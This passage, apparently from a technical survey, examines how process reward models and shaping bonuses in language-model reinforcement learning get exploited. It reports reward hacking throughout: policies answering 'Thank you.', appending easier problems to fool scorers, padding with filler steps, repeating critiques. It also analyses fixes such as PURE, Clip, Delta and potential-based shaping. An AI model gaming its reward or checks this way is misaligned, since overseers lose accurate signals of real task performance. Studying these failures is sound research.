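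Random errors do not average out, however, if training uses the lowest step score in a solution, as PURE approximately does. The lowest score tends to be one that random error pushed down. For ten equally good steps and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score will be about 0.15 too low on average, and this gap grows with the number of steps. PURE avoids this because its scorer always gives the same text the same score. A generative process reward model, whose judgments vary, would slightly favor short solutions under the same rule.

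Voting can partly separate the two kinds of error. Rahman and colleagues judged 788 solution steps by hand and compared their judgments with the labels they use to train their scorers. Labels from a single reading agreed with theirs on 76 percent of steps, and labels from a majority vote over 16 readings agreed on 89 percent, so much of the original error varied between readings. The remaining 11 percent presumably includes some human mistakes and some errors that most readings share. More votes would not remove the shared errors, and a scorer trained on those labels can learn them as if they were correct.

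### "Thank you" as a solution

Cheng and colleagues encountered a fixed error in the scorer when they trained PURE on step scores alone. Training worked well at first, and the best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 percent on five benchmarks, one point more than the same model trained on verifiable rewards. But at training step 270, the scorer's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Reward hacking eventually appeared in every run that used only step scores, and this was its most common form.

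This happens because the scorer reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." doesn't take into account that the text ends there. The line gets a high score because it contains no mathematical error and a good solution could still follow it.

PURE probably made this reply more attractive by basing the reward on the lowest-scoring step. Each additional line of a real solution is another chance for a low score, whereas a single harmless line carries almost no risk.

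To fix this, Cheng and colleagues used the mixture with verifiable rewards on one problem in ten. The scorer would still overrate "Thank you.", but that reply now earned no verifiable reward on those problems, and the policy had no way to distinguish them from the rest. Training stayed stable, and the average rose to 53.3 percent.

They also suggest generative process reward models as a possible fix but leave testing them to future work. A scorer that reads the whole output before judging it could at least detect that the output ends after "Thank you."

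### An easier problem at the end

Rahman and colleagues used scorers of that kind, and their policy exploited a different error. In early runs, they based the reward on the scorer's final verdict without checking the format of the solution. The policy learned to attempt the problem, give an answer, and then append a different problem that it could solve. The scorer judged the appended problem and approved the whole output.

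In one example, the task was to calculate how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a two-element matrix by −1/2 and repeated the same multiplication. It received the full reward of 1.0.

With both scorers that judge individual solution steps, the average training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. With the scorer that gives only a final verdict, training collapsed at about step 400. Judging each solution step therefore didn't prevent the collapse, even when the scorer wrote out its reasons, and it may have made the scorer's error easier to find. All three scorers had been trained on ordinary attempts at single problems, so their training data included nothing like an output containing two problems.

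The format rules fixed this by reducing the reward to zero for a second answer or any text after the answer. An appended problem may still fool the scorer just as easily, but the policy no longer gets a reward for adding one. With these rules, a policy trained with the scorer that writes reasons reached 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for one trained with verifiable rewards.

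Format rules don't require known answers, but a designer has to see or guess an exploit before writing a rule against it, and each rule blocks only one exploit. When Rahman and colleagues added rewards for individual steps, the policy found an exploit that the rules allowed, splitting its solutions into needlessly many steps. A verifiable reward does require known answers, but it lowers the reward for any exploit that produces a wrong answer, including exploits nobody has thought of.

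Both cases resemble a noisy TV only in that training got stuck. The curious agent stays at the screen because it cannot predict what comes next. The language models settled on outputs whose score was entirely predictable, and the text "Thank you." is nothing like random noise.

### When curiosity bonuses return

Some researchers add exploration bonuses to language model training, mostly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs too similar. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen attempts to encourage exploration in reasoning models. Some reward the policy's uncertainty, and others reward novelty, measured by random network distillation or by differences in meaning. These bonuses could bring back the original cause of the noisy-TV problem, since random text is unfamiliar.

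*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction error as the bonus, much as Pathak and colleagues did in games. A small network receives the next token and a representation of the text so far, and predicts the representation of the text with that token added. Adding a known token to a text involves no randomness, so the error could in principle fall to zero everywhere.

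Garbled text will keep earning more reward than ordinary text if the predictor's errors on it stay larger. This may happen in practice because the predictor has two layers, while the representations it is trained to reproduce come from a language model with billions of parameters. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* warns about weak predictors like this one.

Sun and colleagues did not see this happen. On a summarization task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the bonus raised the share of distinct word sequences from 0.21 to 0.28, and the score from the reward model, which supplies the task reward, rose slightly from 0.90 to 0.95. Human raters also found the outputs more diverse. Several features of the training work against random text:

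- The reward model scores the finished summary, and nonsense should score badly.
- The KL penalty makes odd tokens expensive. Suppose the policy learns to write some token half the time where the reference model gives it one chance in a million. At a penalty weight of 0.05, one of the values they tested, that token costs about 0.66. Training raised the average reward model score by about 1.5 in total, so three such tokens would more than cancel the gain.
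- The curiosity bonus has a small weight, which Sun and colleagues chose because the raw bonus was much larger than the task reward.
- A token earns no bonus if it was the policy's most likely choice. About 20 percent of tokens remain eligible.

The last of these limits how often ordinary text receives the bonus, but it offers little protection against random text, where nearly every token is an unlikely choice and so would qualify. It does help in normal training. When Sun and colleagues applied the bonus to all tokens, diversity was about the same as before, but the reward model score fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Their main experiments always keep the task reward and the KL penalty, so they don't show what the curiosity bonus would do by itself.

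A bonus for improbable text is more dangerous. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that an agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. A language model is in this position because it picks its tokens at random from its own probabilities. If each token earns the negative logarithm of its probability under the policy, the average bonus is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A curious agent with a perfect model also earns an average bonus equal to entropy in front of a TV, so the original cause carries over in full.

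*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a method for training a model without known answers. It mainly rewards internally consistent reasoning, and adds a curiosity reward for steps to which the model gave low probability. A penalty term keeps a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the curiosity reward. This blocks the easiest exploit, inserting a few bizarre tokens into otherwise normal text, but the curiosity reward still goes to improbable steps whether or not they are useful.

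*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also rewards surprising reasoning, measured by a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, but only when a verifier has confirmed the final answer. Correct solutions compete for the bonus only with other correct solutions to the same problem. In small pilot experiments, an entropy bonus did equally well but was less stable, and versions that built entropy into the advantage collapsed below the baseline. The verifier keeps the policy from earning the bonus with purely random text, which will almost never contain the right answer. It may not prevent padding, because a policy could in principle surround a correct solution with odd but harmless sentences and still earn the bonus.

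*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to mathematical reasoning, using the language model's internal activations as input. The method consistently outperformed DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, with each novelty bonus tested. The same technique failed in the grid world when its input never repeated, which is a reason for some caution because random strings of tokens almost never repeat either. But a garbled answer to a mathematics problem earns no reward for correctness, and the grid-world agents had no such reward to lose.

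Tasks without checkable answers lack this protection. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which deals with such tasks, includes an optional bonus for outputs whose internal representation differs from those of other outputs for the same prompt. One nonsensical output among several sensible ones would probably score high. The researchers standardize the bonus and give it a weight of 0.1, so its influence is small. In a group of eight outputs, no standardized score can exceed about 2.6, which limits the bonus to 0.26. Any further protection has to come from the main reward, which is based on comparing outputs in pairs.

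Exploration makes the scorer's own mistakes easier to find. In the earlier example, the policy wrote an overrated reply once in 1,000 outputs and had a 40 percent chance of producing it in a given training step. If a diversity bonus made unusual replies ten times as common, that chance would rise to 99.4 percent.

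## Collecting the same bonus again and again

A policy can exploit even a scorer that makes no mistakes if it can earn the same reward repeatedly. In a well-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, because it earned the reward while heading toward the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

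OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat that circled instead of racing. In the game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. Strictly, the points were the game's own score and hadn't been added to help the agent learn, but the agent could collect them repeatedly, like the bicycle's bonus.

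### Why more steps bring more reward

In a 2016 lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Toryn Klassen reduced the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each move between positions costs 1, and the final move to the goal earns 100, so riding straight there from the first position is worth 97. A bonus of 3 for each move between positions toward the goal raises this to 106, but moving forward and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, where it used to cost 2. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can always do better by making one more round trip before it finishes.

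If each step earns a bonus of c and the episode lasts n steps, the bonuses add up to n·c. When c is positive, a policy can raise its return by lengthening the episode. Discounting limits the sum to c/(1 − γ), but this limit can be high. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the discounted bonuses in an endless episode add up to 90.

Language model training usually lacks even this limit, because γ is normally 1. Yang and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that every text is finite. But the policy determines where the text ends, so it controls n up to the maximum length, which was 2,048 tokens in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues. Unlike the bicycle, the policy doesn't need to return to an earlier position to collect more reward, because any further step that scores above zero adds to the total.

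A penalty on each step can have the opposite effect and teach the agent to stop too early. In a maze where the episode ends only at the goal, a penalty of 1 per step teaches the agent to take the shortest route. A language model, however, can stop at any time, even without solving the problem. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an attempt takes 20 steps and succeeds one time in ten. The attempt then has an expected return of 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, while stopping immediately returns 0. Even a policy that always succeeded would get 1 − 2 = −1, so it would do better to stop. If the penalty is small enough, attempting the problem is better than stopping. At 0.001 per step, the attempt's expected return is 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08.

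### Filler in mathematical solutions

The clearest counterpart in text generation is the experiment in which Gao and colleagues added the scores of a process reward model to a verifiable reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for up to five epochs and measured its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. They tested it both with the most probable token chosen every time and with tokens sampled at random from the policy's probabilities:

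| Reward used in training | Accuracy, most probable tokens (%) | Accuracy, sampled tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Task reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Task reward + outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Task reward + step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |

With step scores, the policy lost more than half its original accuracy on the first measure within one epoch. Gao and colleagues report this early result because performance got significantly worse in later epochs. The outcome reward model made almost no difference. That model also gives a learned score, but only once per solution, so extra steps do not earn it again.

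Under the step scores, solutions grew longer and had many more steps. The policy filled them with short steps that did not help solve the problem, and eventually with single words or emoji. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …, it began with "Understand pattern.", which scored 0.98. "Find known numbers." scored 0.97, "Establish formula." 0.96, "Plug numbers into formula." 0.94 and "Solve." 0.93. None of these steps contains any mathematics. Much later in the solution, an emoji scored 0.20 and the single word "nothing" scored 0.13.

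The return for this sample was 146.42. A step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps. A five-step solution with a score of 0.95 on each step and a correct answer would have had a return of 9.75.

The first few scores are far too generous, probably because the automatic labels are lenient toward steps like "Understand pattern.", which do nothing to stop another model from reaching the answer. But a stricter scorer would not have been enough. A later score of 0.13 marks the step as probably wrong but still adds 0.13 to the return, because the scores never fall below zero. Even a perfect scorer would have to give full marks to a true but useless statement if it judged only correctness.

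With these weights, six filler steps scored at 0.9 add 5.4 to the return, more than the 5 for a correct answer. A wrong solution with six extra filler steps therefore earns more than an otherwise equal solution that is correct. If the weight of the correct answer were raised to 50, 56 filler steps would still outweigh it. At any weight, a correct solution with filler earns more than the same solution without it.

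The policy could have added filler and still answered correctly, so the incentive to add steps does not by itself explain the fall in accuracy. Two other effects probably contributed. Once solutions have more than 100 steps, differences in length affect the return more than differences in correctness. At 0.9 per step, an attempt with 150 filler steps earns 27 more than one with 120, while a correct answer adds only 5. Filler also takes few tokens. "Solve." earns 0.93 for a few tokens, whereas a real calculation might take dozens and earn little more. Under a length limit, a policy can therefore fit in more steps by replacing its reasoning with filler.

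### Length penalties and averages

Two common remedies are to subtract a penalty for each step and to divide each step's score by the number of steps. The second, called length normalization, turns the sum of the scores into their average. Gao and colleagues checked both without training a policy. They took a correct solution, padded it, and compared the return of the padded version with that of the original. One example was a word problem about sharing baseball cards, with the answer 110. They padded solutions in three ways:

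- adding nonsense steps at the end, such as "Step done." and "Step end."
- repeating a step from the middle
- repeating the last sentence, such as "The answer is: 110"

With the length penalty, padded solutions could earn more reward than the original in all three tests. Length normalization failed only when the last sentence was repeated enough times.

If each step has a score of s and a constant penalty of c, its net reward is s − c. With s at 0.9 and c at 0.1, each filler step still earns 0.8. Raising c above 0.9 would make filler lose reward, but the same penalty applies to useful steps. These score about the same as filler, so they would earn almost nothing or lose reward too, and the policy would have a reason to stop early.

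Gao and colleagues describe their penalty as constant, but in their appendix's formula it grows with each step, so step j loses j·c. This growing penalty eventually stops filler from adding to the return, though perhaps not soon enough. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.01, every filler step before the 90th still adds to it.

An average rises only if the added steps score higher than the existing average. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. Adding seven copies of a sentence that scores 0.95 raises the average to about 0.91, while adding seven nonsense steps that score 0.3 lowers it to 0.45. The first case would explain the test results if the scorer rated the repeated final answer highly, which is plausible because the sentence was correct and the preceding steps supported it. Averaging keeps the reward from exceeding 1, but a policy can still raise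 it by repeating its highest-scoring step.

### Why a bounded share also led to longer solutions

Rahman and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained with their step-augmented reward. The share of steps judged correct makes up 40 percent of this reward, so it adds at most 0.4 no matter how many steps a solution has. Even so, the average number of steps and the training reward both rose steadily, a pattern they call step inflation.

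In one example, the problem is to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80, but took 39 steps at training step 270 to reach the same correct answer, 70. The earlier solution converted 17 in base b to b + 7 in one step. The later one used three steps to introduce the number, write it as 1·b + 7, and simplify this to b + 7.

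Extra steps raise a reward based on the share of correct steps only if they are correct, because each wrong step then counts for less. If the process reward model marks two of 19 steps as wrong, the share is 89.5 percent. Adding 20 easy, correct steps raises the share to 94.9 percent and the reward by about 0.02, although both errors remain.

Even an increase of 0.02 can affect training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when there are no larger ones. Suppose all 16 solutions receive a favorable verdict and each has two steps marked wrong, but eight have 19 steps and eight have 39. Their rewards differ only by the 0.02, so the longer solutions get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. Right and wrong solutions would get these same advantages if half of the 16 were right and half were wrong.

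The incentive to add steps weakens as solutions get longer. With the same two wrong steps, going from 39 to 59 steps would add about 0.007 to the reward, a third of the gain from the previous 20 steps. If the process reward model marks every step as correct, more steps add nothing. These limits may explain why the damage was milder than in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where each new step added its full score to the reward. Still, the step-augmented reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four formulas that Rahman and colleagues tested. The other three averaged between 41 and 44 percent on three benchmarks.

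Selective advantage also produced step inflation when Rahman and colleagues trained with it without a penalty on steps, even though it awards nothing for a correct step. They explain that the process reward model has trouble judging very long solutions and marks few of their steps as wrong. A long failed solution could therefore escape nearly all of its penalty, while a long successful one keeps nearly all of its credit. A policy can gain from length without any explicit reward for it, if length makes the scorer less likely to find errors. (Their global step-reward led to the opposite problem, solutions with a single step.)

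### Reports from 2026

Agents that use tools can repeat useful actions as well as filler. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with GRPO and process rewards that encouraged it to inspect the footage, reason and reflect. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. After the 30th update, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers suggest that the agent overused the rewarded behaviors and used up its limited number of interactions. Inspecting footage is sensible for a video editor, so the judge may well have scored each turn correctly, but the agent had no reason to stop inspecting and finish the job. By contrast, *ProCredit* (2026) rewards an agent only for changes in the share of acceptance checks that pass, so another inspection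 would earn nothing.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy writes critiques and receives a process reward for matching critiques written by people. This reward was initially based on recall, the share of the human critiques that the model's critiques covered. Recall cannot exceed 1, but writing more critiques never lowers it, and the model learned to write far too many. Its training reward increased while its benchmark results got worse.

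They then used an F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's critiques that match a human one). This should have penalized surplus critiques. But after longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward declined. A likely explanation is that each copy of a good critique counted as another match. For example, if one of two critiques matches, precision is 50 percent. Adding eight more copies of the matching critique raises it to 90 percent. The same dilution occurs in step inflation. The researchers then instructed the model that measures similarity to check first for repeated arguments.

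Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that language models trained on dense rewards frequently try to "farm" them by repeating early steps known to earn partial credit. They used a language model to check solutions to one competition problem for five milestones. To prevent farming, they gave credit for each milestone only once and subtracted 0.3 for circular reasoning that did not reach the right answer.

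Credit that a policy can earn only once may still encourage it to stop early. Clay and colleagues warn that if every milestone earns the same amount, say 0.15, a policy may complete three and stop because the reward is already good enough. They therefore made later milestones worth more, with rewards of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, while a correct answer earned 1. Training with these rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this problem from 3.9 percent to 92.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when only the correct answer earned a reward. The result shows that frequent rewards need not lead to repetition, but not how well a general scorer would work, because Clay and colleagues designed the milestones for this problem.

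An agent can also fall into a loop that isn't the best way to earn reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a text version of a small boat-race grid, where arrow tiles around a circuit give rewards. They told the models the available actions, but not the goal or how the rewards worked. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the task, ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow tile. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it continued.

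The loop earned less reward than racing properly. GPT-5-mini collected 9.43 on average, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, collected 24.07. Çağatan and Zhao call the loop reward hacking, but it is better understood as a failure to find a more rewarding policy. When they trained smaller models on several of their grid tasks, the gap widened between the reward the models received and a hidden measure of intended behavior. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to models settling on a locally rewarding strategy before they discover a better one. Finer credit assignment did not solve the problem.

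### Which formulas reward extra steps

This failure carries over to language model critics with its cause intact. The match is exact when training adds up step scores that are never negative. Other formulas give the policy a weaker reason to repeat itself, or none, depending on what one more step adds to the total:

| How training combines the step scores | Gain from one more step with score s | When extra steps help |
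|---|---|---|
| Sum | s | Whenever s is above zero, up to the length limit |
| Sum with a constant penalty c | s − c | Whenever s is above c, up to the length limit |
| Sum with a penalty of j·c at step j | s − j·c | Until about step s/c |
| Average of n scores, with current average A | (s − A)/(n + 1) | Whenever s is above A |
| Share of n steps judged correct, with w judged wrong | w/(n(n + 1)) if the new step is judged correct | As long as at least one step is judged wrong |
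| Sum of penalties for faults only | Zero at best | Never |

RELC, Cao and colleagues' method, fits two of these formulas. In the film-review task, praise earned a positive bonus, so the sum could grow with every positive word, but the 20-token limit kept it small. The same reward would be much riskier for long texts. In the toxicity and summarization tasks, GPT-3.5 only penalized faults, so the policy could not gain by writing more, although a shorter text gave it fewer chances to be penalized.

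A formula can also keep the step scores but remove the gain from adding steps. Gao and colleagues' Clip and Delta do this by bounding the sum of the scores, and PURE does it by relying on the lowest score.

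## Bonuses that cannot be accumulated

Ng and colleagues proposed a bonus that would have removed the bicycle agent's reason to ride in circles, because it takes back on every retreat exactly what it paid for the advance. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's four-position version of the bicycle problem, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to the reward for each move forward, but they now subtract 3 for each move back. Every move also has a reward of −1, so a move forward and back totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus.

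### Why a loop earns nothing

Without discounting, the bonuses along a path from s₀ to s_N add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last potentials remain. A loop ends where it began, so its bonuses add up to zero regardless of its length.

The γ in the formula keeps the cancellation exact when later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3, then back. The first move gives a bonus of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. The second gives a penalty of 3, which discounting reduces to 2.97. If the designer left γ out of the formula, the agent would gain 3, lose 2.97, and have a small net gain from every round trip.

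The proof that the best policy stays the same takes only a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward R and the best return after that:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

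Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The reward in this second equation is R + F, so Q* − Φ is the highest expected return in the problem with the bonus. In each state, the bonus lowers the value of every action by the same Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The same identity holds for the returns of any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus of another form changes the best policy in some environment.

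The theorem holds for every potential, so a badly chosen one can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policy. The ideal potential is the highest expected return from each state, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. Ng and colleagues approximated it in their grid experiments, where a move succeeded 80 percent of the time, as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a mathematics problem with a verifiable reward, the ideal potential of a partial solution is the chance that the best possible continuation reaches the right answer.

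### Episodes that end in different places

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it cannot favor one over another. The final potential Φ(s_N) is also harmless if all episodes end in the same state, as they do at the bicycle's goal. It matters when the agent can choose where to end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, entering the first is worth 1,000 and entering the second is worth 110, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward.

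Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, so the final step removes the potential the agent has built up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally removes the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to remove what it added.

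This condition is important for language models because every finished text is a different final state. Suppose a language model critic scores each partial text and training uses those scores as potentials. If the finished text keeps its score, the bonuses add up to that score minus the score of the prompt. Training then favors finished texts that the critic scores highly, just as it would with an outcome reward model. If the finished text has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(prompt), the same for every answer to that prompt.

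A constant total has no effect in the simplest form of GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes it. But an algorithm that credits each step only with the rewards that follow it would give a step the task reward minus the potential of the text before it. That potential does not depend on the step itself, so, like a value network's prediction, it can make the advantage less noisy without changing the policy's training objective.

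### Potentials that depend on history

An exploration bonus depends on the agent's history, so a potential over the current state cannot express it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory by treating everything the agent has observed during training as part of the state, which turns the problem into a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The potential φ(h) is then a function of the whole history h, and the bonus is γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

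They prove that this form is necessary and sufficient to preserve the best learning strategy, meaning the best way to explore and learn in a family of environments. Preserving the final policy in a single environment requires more, because φ still depends on what the agent did when the episode ends, so the problem of final states remains. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) sets the potential to zero at the last step, much as Grześ does. Lidayan and colleagues object that information keeps its value after an episode ends.

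Their alternative is a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training, so for any ε > 0, its remaining rise eventually becomes smaller than ε. From then on, a policy that is best with the bonus is less than ε worse than the best policy without it.

In one test, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. With a bonus for varied recent behavior instead, the agent kept switching between the right lever and the others.

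Mountain Car gave a more realistic test. The car loses 1 point per time step and has to build momentum on one slope before it can climb the other to the goal. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses based on distance from the lowest point of the valley:

- Paying for the distance at every step taught the agent to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal would have ended the payments.
- Using the current distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost the bonus whenever it rolled back.
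- Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached in training helped the agent reach the goal sooner, and it did not learn to avoid the goal.

They also suggest a version of curiosity that would not keep an agent in front of static. Part of this curiosity bonus rewards improvements in the forward model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. Accuracy has an upper limit, so static cannot raise it forever.

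A frozen language model critic does not meet this condition because it scores each text separately, so its score can fall whenever a new text begins. A trainer could instead give a bonus only when the policy beats its previous best score on a problem, but that bonus would shrink to zero as its best scores approached the maximum.

### Delta: subtracting the next step's score

Gao and colleagues' policy wrote filler when training added up step scores, so they designed two remedies, Delta and Clip. Delta gives each step a bonus equal to its own score minus the next step's score, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step receives its full score, and the last receives no bonus because the verifiable reward already covers the final answer.

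Suppose a solution has five steps and the first four score 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.60. The bonuses are 0.10, −0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0. They add up to 0.90, the score of the first step, because the other scores cancel. Their total cannot exceed 1, however many steps the policy adds. A correct answer adds 5, so the highest possible return is 6, whereas the padded solution in the earlier experiment received 146.42.

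This resembles potential-based shaping but does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the policy can choose its first step for its score. Raising that score from 0.60 to 0.98 adds 0.38 to the return, as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 7.6 percentage points. A vague opening such as "Understand pattern." could therefore earn a higher return than a more useful one that scores lower.

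Delta also departs from the theorem in its timing, because the bonus for a step subtracts the score of the next step, which the policy has not written yet. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from a given step onward, the later scores cancel, and the step receives credit equal to its own score plus the reward for correctness, as Gao and colleagues derive in their appendix. Under a true potential-based bonus, the remaining score would be that of the text before the step, which the step cannot influence.

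Delta stops scores from accumulating, but training still favors high-scoring steps at every point in the solution. Training may also encourage the policy to delay finishing, because the final step earns credit only for correctness, while each earlier step also earns its own score.

### Clip: scores that can only subtract

Clip replaces each score with min(score − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η at 0.7, a step that scores 0.98 would add 0 to the return, and the emoji that scored 0.20 would subtract 0.50 instead of adding 0.20. No extra step can raise the return, and in Gao and colleagues' tests on padded solutions, Clip lowered it further as the padding grew.

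A reward that is never positive favors short answers. Suppose one sound step in ten is mistakenly scored 0.40 and so loses 0.30. The average loss is 0.03 per step, or 0.60 for a 20-step solution and 0.15 for a 5-step one. If a correct answer is worth 5, the longer method has to succeed 9 percentage points more often to earn the same return. This discourages padding on easy problems, but it may also discourage careful solutions to hard ones. A lower threshold would reduce the bias but let more bad steps go unpenalized.

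The two methods work better together than their separate descriptions suggest. Gao and colleagues clip the scores first and then apply Delta to the results. Clipping sets the score of every step at or above the threshold to zero, so the policy gains nothing from improving an opening that already meets the threshold. It also gains nothing from postponing the end, because a step that meets the threshold receives the same bonus as a final step. Only steps below the threshold still affect training, and their bonuses do not accumulate.

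Gao and colleagues repeated their MATH experiment with each version:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, most probable tokens (%) | Accuracy, sampled tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Task reward + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Task reward + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Task reward + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

All three versions prevented the collapse, but the improvement over the task reward alone was small. On the first measure, the combination gained 0.86 percentage points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems.

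The results for six Qwen models show a similar pattern. With sampled tokens, the combination beat the task reward alone on every model, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. With the most probable tokens, it gained up to 0.9 points on five models and lost 0.4 on the other, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose or fell by less than half a point. The bonuses seem to have made the policies more consistent on problems they could already solve, with little sign that they helped the policies solve new ones.

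### PURE: crediting only the worst step

When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin the answer. Cheng and colleagues noticed that training summed the scores instead, and designed PURE so that training would also use the lowest score. In its exact form, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return, and every later step receives zero. The weighting by e^{−r/T} introduced earlier approximates this rule without any other change to the training code.

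Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a solution from their training run, in which the policy had to rotate one complex number around another. The first three steps only plan the work, and the next six carry it out. The table shows how much credit each step receives before training subtracts a baseline. The column for T = 1 follows their illustration, and the last column applies the same formula with T = 0.1, the value they used in training.

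| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum, T = 1 | Credit from the minimum, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
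| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the sum, training makes the three planning steps more likely because they come first and score well, even though the attempt fails. It makes all six working steps less likely, including the two that the scorer approved. The policy can improve its return by planning and then not doing the work.

When the minimum is used, a failed attempt lowers the probability of every step, much as a verifiable reward would. At T = 1, the largest reduction falls on step 5, where the first mistake occurs. At T = 0.1, the reduction is almost equal for all steps up to the worst one, so the method locates the error less precisely than the illustration suggests.

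The sum failed in just this way during training. Both Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs that used it collapsed at step 25, even though one also had verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems. The policy learned to write out its thinking without solving the problem. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30 percent, below the untrained model's 39.5.

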